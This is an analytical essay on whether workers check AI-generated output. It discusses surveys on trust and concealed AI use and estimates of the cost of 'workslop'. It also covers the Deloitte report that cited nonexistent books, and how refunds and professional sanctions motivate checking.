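People were at least three times as likely to say that AI had made evaluation harder as to say it had made any other kind of thinking harder. In written comments, they described gathering less information and doing less of the task themselves, but verifying and supervising more. But over half said that even evaluation took less effort than before, so the survey doesn't show that checking uses up the effort AI saves.

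Reports of "less effort" are also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues point out that AI may have made the same amount of thinking easier, or people may have left the thinking to the AI or done less of it. An analyst could truthfully report less effort either because a new tool finds the source of every figure, which lowers the effort cost *c(e)*, or because the analyst has stopped looking at the sources, which lowers the effort *e* itself.

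In the survey, each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. At that rate, a 60% chance of reporting it would fall to 43%. People who felt able to evaluate the AI's output reported more critical thinking, which fits Huang and colleagues' prediction that people who are better at checking do more of it. These are correlations, though, and people may be saving effort sensibly if they trust AI most on the tasks it does best.

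Explaining why they hadn't thought critically, 83 of the 319 respondents mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was unimportant, and 44 said they lacked time. One sales representative had little time to consider the AI's answers because missing a daily quota meant risking the job. Another 11 people regarded checking as somebody else's job, including a writer of marketing pages who left it to another part of the team. The researchers dropped 14 respondents for low-effort answers, which is sensible but may have removed some of the least careful workers.

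*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a much larger study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also found that employees who trusted AI more at work were less likely to engage with it critically. Employees who knew more about AI were more likely to do so.

### How many people hide their use of AI?

Surveys put the share of workers who hide their AI use anywhere from a third to two-thirds, partly because they ask about different things. The sponsors also have an interest in the answers. KPMG advises companies on AI, WalkMe sells software that helps employees use it, and Use.AI sells access to several AI models. PagerDuty and Employment Hero sell software to employers. The figures below come from WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), from Employment Hero, and from press reports in HR Grapevine (*Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?*, 2025), The Next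 Web (*Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*) and TechRadar (*'Intentionally hide using AI'*).

| Sponsor | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | They conceal how they use AI at work | 57% |
| WalkMe | 2,037 US workers who use AI | They have passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| Use.AI | 7,200 adults in the US, Europe and Latin America | They would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name | 46% |
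| PagerDuty | Office professionals | They have used AI tools they thought were not permitted | 66% |
| Employment Hero | Generation Z workers | They use AI without their employer's knowledge | 42% |

The same figure can mean different things in different reports. HR Grapevine writes that 57% of employees admit to concealing how they use AI, while Entrepreneur's *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* writes that 57% have used it without disclosing it. Someone who has AI correct her grammar and doesn't think to mention it has used AI without disclosing it, but she hasn't concealed it.

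The 57% who conceal their AI use are probably a share of AI users rather than of all workers. HR Grapevine reports that 58% of workers in the study intentionally use AI, so if 57% of all workers concealed it, hardly anyone would use it openly. If the figure does refer to users, then out of 100 employees, 42 don't use AI, 33 use it and conceal this, and 25 use it openly. Of the 75 who haven't told their manager they use AI, 33, or 44%, would be using it.

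WalkMe's figure has fallen sharply, from 48.7% in 2025. Its earlier survey covered 1,000 US workers who used AI, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. People may have become more honest, or they may no longer think that submitting a chatbot's draft means passing it off as their own work. WalkMe says that workers are becoming more comfortable, not more deceptive. In *Workers are lying less about AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggests that lying has become unnecessary. If so, employers may see no more of their workers' AI use than before.

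In Use.AI's results, 46% of people would hide their own AI use, and 54% think others should disclose theirs. These figures don't show that anyone has a double standard, because the 54% who want disclosure could be exactly the 54% who didn't say they would hide their own use. The Next Web nevertheless sees a contradiction in the results.

These questions don't cover whether people checked the AI's output. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Euronews, 2026) describes another Use.AI survey, of 9,684 workers, in which 64% said they had used AI to complete work they could not have done alone. This is a more direct warning about accuracy, because a person who can't do a task will often struggle to tell whether the AI has done it well. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 people mentioned trouble inspecting AI answers, for example because they lacked the knowledge.

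### Why people keep quiet

Workers have a reason to hide AI use even if they check the output carefully. A 2025 Duke University study of more than 4,400 people, as summarised by Employment Hero, found that colleagues judge employees who use AI as lazier and less competent. Managers who didn't use AI were also less likely to hire candidates who did.

The software company Atlassian reports a similar penalty in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. Participants in its experiment rated a colleague's effort, competence and laziness, and said how willing they were to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a prominent project. Atlassian also asked participants how their own teams viewed AI, from "prohibited" to "celebrated", to see whether this changed the penalty.

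Such a penalty for admitting AI use applies whether or not people check the output. Suppose two analysts have AI draft a report on vans. One traces every figure to its source and the other forwards the draft unread. If both admit to using AI, both look lazy, and the careful one loses more because her colleagues underestimate her more. So both keep quiet, and their manager doesn't learn that either report might need a second look. A firm that wants to know about AI use would do better to ask for a record of what people checked and credit them for the checking.

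### When the recipient does the repairs

Some of the effort a worker saves becomes work for a colleague. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but has too little substance to be of real use, a definition quoted in Fortune (2025). In their September 2025 survey of full-time US desk workers, 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month. BetterUp reports 1,004 respondents, while Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* reports 1,150.

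Recipients said that each incident took them about two hours to resolve. From their salaries, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 a month, and University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports their estimate for a firm of 10,000 people as $9 million a year. The second figure follows from the first if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop:

10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

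The survey's numbers are hard to reconcile. At a wage of $45 an hour, for example, $186 a month pays for about four hours, or two incidents at about two hours each. But respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. If two pieces were 15.4% of the total, they received only about 13 pieces of work a month. More likely, people ignore much of the workslop they get or deal with it in far less than two hours.

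The estimate also leaves out the time the sender saves. If a sender saves three hours by not checking and the recipient spends two on repairs, the firm gains an hour, even if that is unfair to the recipient. If the sender saves only half an hour, the firm loses an hour and a half. Recipients also can't be sure that AI wrote what they received, and people sent each other poor work long before AI, so some of this repair work isn't new.

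Among managers, 54% report receiving workslop, compared with 38.5% of employees who don't manage anyone, so much of the time spent fixing it may be hidden in managers' hours.

According to Entrepreneur, about half of the recipients thought less of the sender's creativity and reliability afterward. This penalizes careless work only when the recipient notices the problem. Recipients will think less of someone who sends an empty slide deck, but they may miss one wrong total in a polished report and think better of its author.

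A survey sponsored by Zapier, which sells automation software, uses the word workslop more broadly. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 US users of AI in companies spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output. That is 11% of a 40-hour week, close to the 9% of task time that METR's programmers spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output. But Zapier's figure isn't limited to poor work from colleagues, so much of it is probably the ordinary effort of delegation. The 92% of respondents who said that AI made them more productive could still be right, since someone who saves ten hours and spends 4.5 revising AI output is 5.5 hours ahead.

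Half of WalkMe's respondents said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. The question covers every task they have ever tried with AI, so even a rare problem could produce a figure this high. If it happened on one task in a hundred, half of all users would have experienced it after about 70 tasks.

### Invented references in a government report

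In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system used to enforce welfare rules. Letters released by that department and the Department of Finance show that Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that do not exist. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article. According to a journalist's enquiry, it used the article to support a point even though the article argued against the kind of policy under review.

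Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its team had used AI for two small jobs just before issuing the report: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations from a list of sources. Both look like jobs that barely need checking, which may partly explain why the errors got through.

Deloitte's team should have caught the errors. The firm had trained its staff to review all AI output against the source materials. On 2 September, it wrote that a review had taken place and had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility, saying that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". An outsider can't tell from these letters whether someone checked the citations badly or hardly at all, and the client couldn't tell from the report either.

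The errors became known seven weeks after the report's date, when a welfare academic took them to a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*. The journalist contacted the employment department, which asked Deloitte for an explanation the same afternoon. Five days later the journalist sent another query about court cases the report cited. Deloitte then reviewed the whole report again and found more errors, so it could have found at least some of them earlier by looking harder.

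The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had no particular reason to suspect the references. It had agreed to the use of one AI tool, for analysing computer code. In a letter of 8 September, it complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the citation errors, although Deloitte had told the finance department that it had done so. The department also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

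In the same letter, the department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. A spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000 on a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The firm therefore gave back about 22% of its fee and also did the second review. It delivered a corrected report on 26 September and said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. The Australian Greens, who oppose such outsourcing, called the refund measly in their statement *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

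A second case involved a healthcare report that Deloitte wrote for a government in Canada at a cost of $1 million, according to Entrepreneur. As in the first case, someone outside the firm made the problem public. A Canadian newspaper reported that the document cited nonexistent academic papers, and Deloitte Canada responded that it was revising the report.

Invented references are unusually easy to expose because any reader can search for a book, and its supposed author knows she didn't write it. A mistake in the analysis of the computer code could have gone unnoticed for years. The known cases therefore overrepresent false citations relative to other errors, and they can't show how often people neglect to check. Suppose outsiders expose 20 faulty reports a year among 10,000. That would happen if 2% of the reports were faulty and outsiders exposed one in ten of those, but also if 20% were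 faulty and outsiders exposed one in a hundred of those.

### How refunds and suspensions work as penalties

A refund works much like the fines discussed earlier, which motivate checking cheaply if whoever is at fault has something to lose. Its effect depends on how likely the error is to come out. Suppose, with invented odds, that half of such reports contain false references if nobody checks them, that a careful check finds them all, and that outsiders expose one faulty report in ten. Skipping the check then costs the firm an expected refund of

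0.5 × 0.1 × A$97,587 ≈ A$4,900

At A$200 an hour, that would pay for about 24 hours of checking, which should be plenty for a list of references. But if outsiders expose only one error in a thousand, as might happen with a subtle flaw in the analysis, the expected refund is about A$49, which would pay for about 15 minutes. Bad publicity may cost a consulting firm far more than the refund, but only if the error becomes public.

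A client can make exposure more likely by checking a few references itself. If a tenth of a faulty report's references are false, a client that looks up ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one false reference. This takes perhaps an hour, and it raises the refund the firm can expect to pay if it skips the check to about A$32,000. The client can't do the same for the analysis, because checking part of it requires much the same expertise the client was paying for.

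The firm also pays any refund, although its staff have to make the effort. Deloitte wrote that it was taking appropriate action under its internal policies but did not say what action. Unless the penalty reaches the people who should have checked the work, it only gives the firm a stronger reason to supervise them, and the firm also has trouble observing their effort.

Workers bear professional sanctions personally. A pharmacist in Lee and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT to help write professional development records that she had to submit for review. She double-checked them because she might otherwise be suspended. If a suspension would cost her $20,000 in income and skipping the check carried a 1 in 200 chance of suspension, her expected loss from skipping it would be $100, enough to justify an hour or two of checking.

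Suspension can be a strong penalty because it takes away future income, which is usually far more than the pay for one piece of work. But a severe penalty can also make errors harder to find, because someone who discovers an error after signing has good reason not to report it, especially if nobody else is likely to check.
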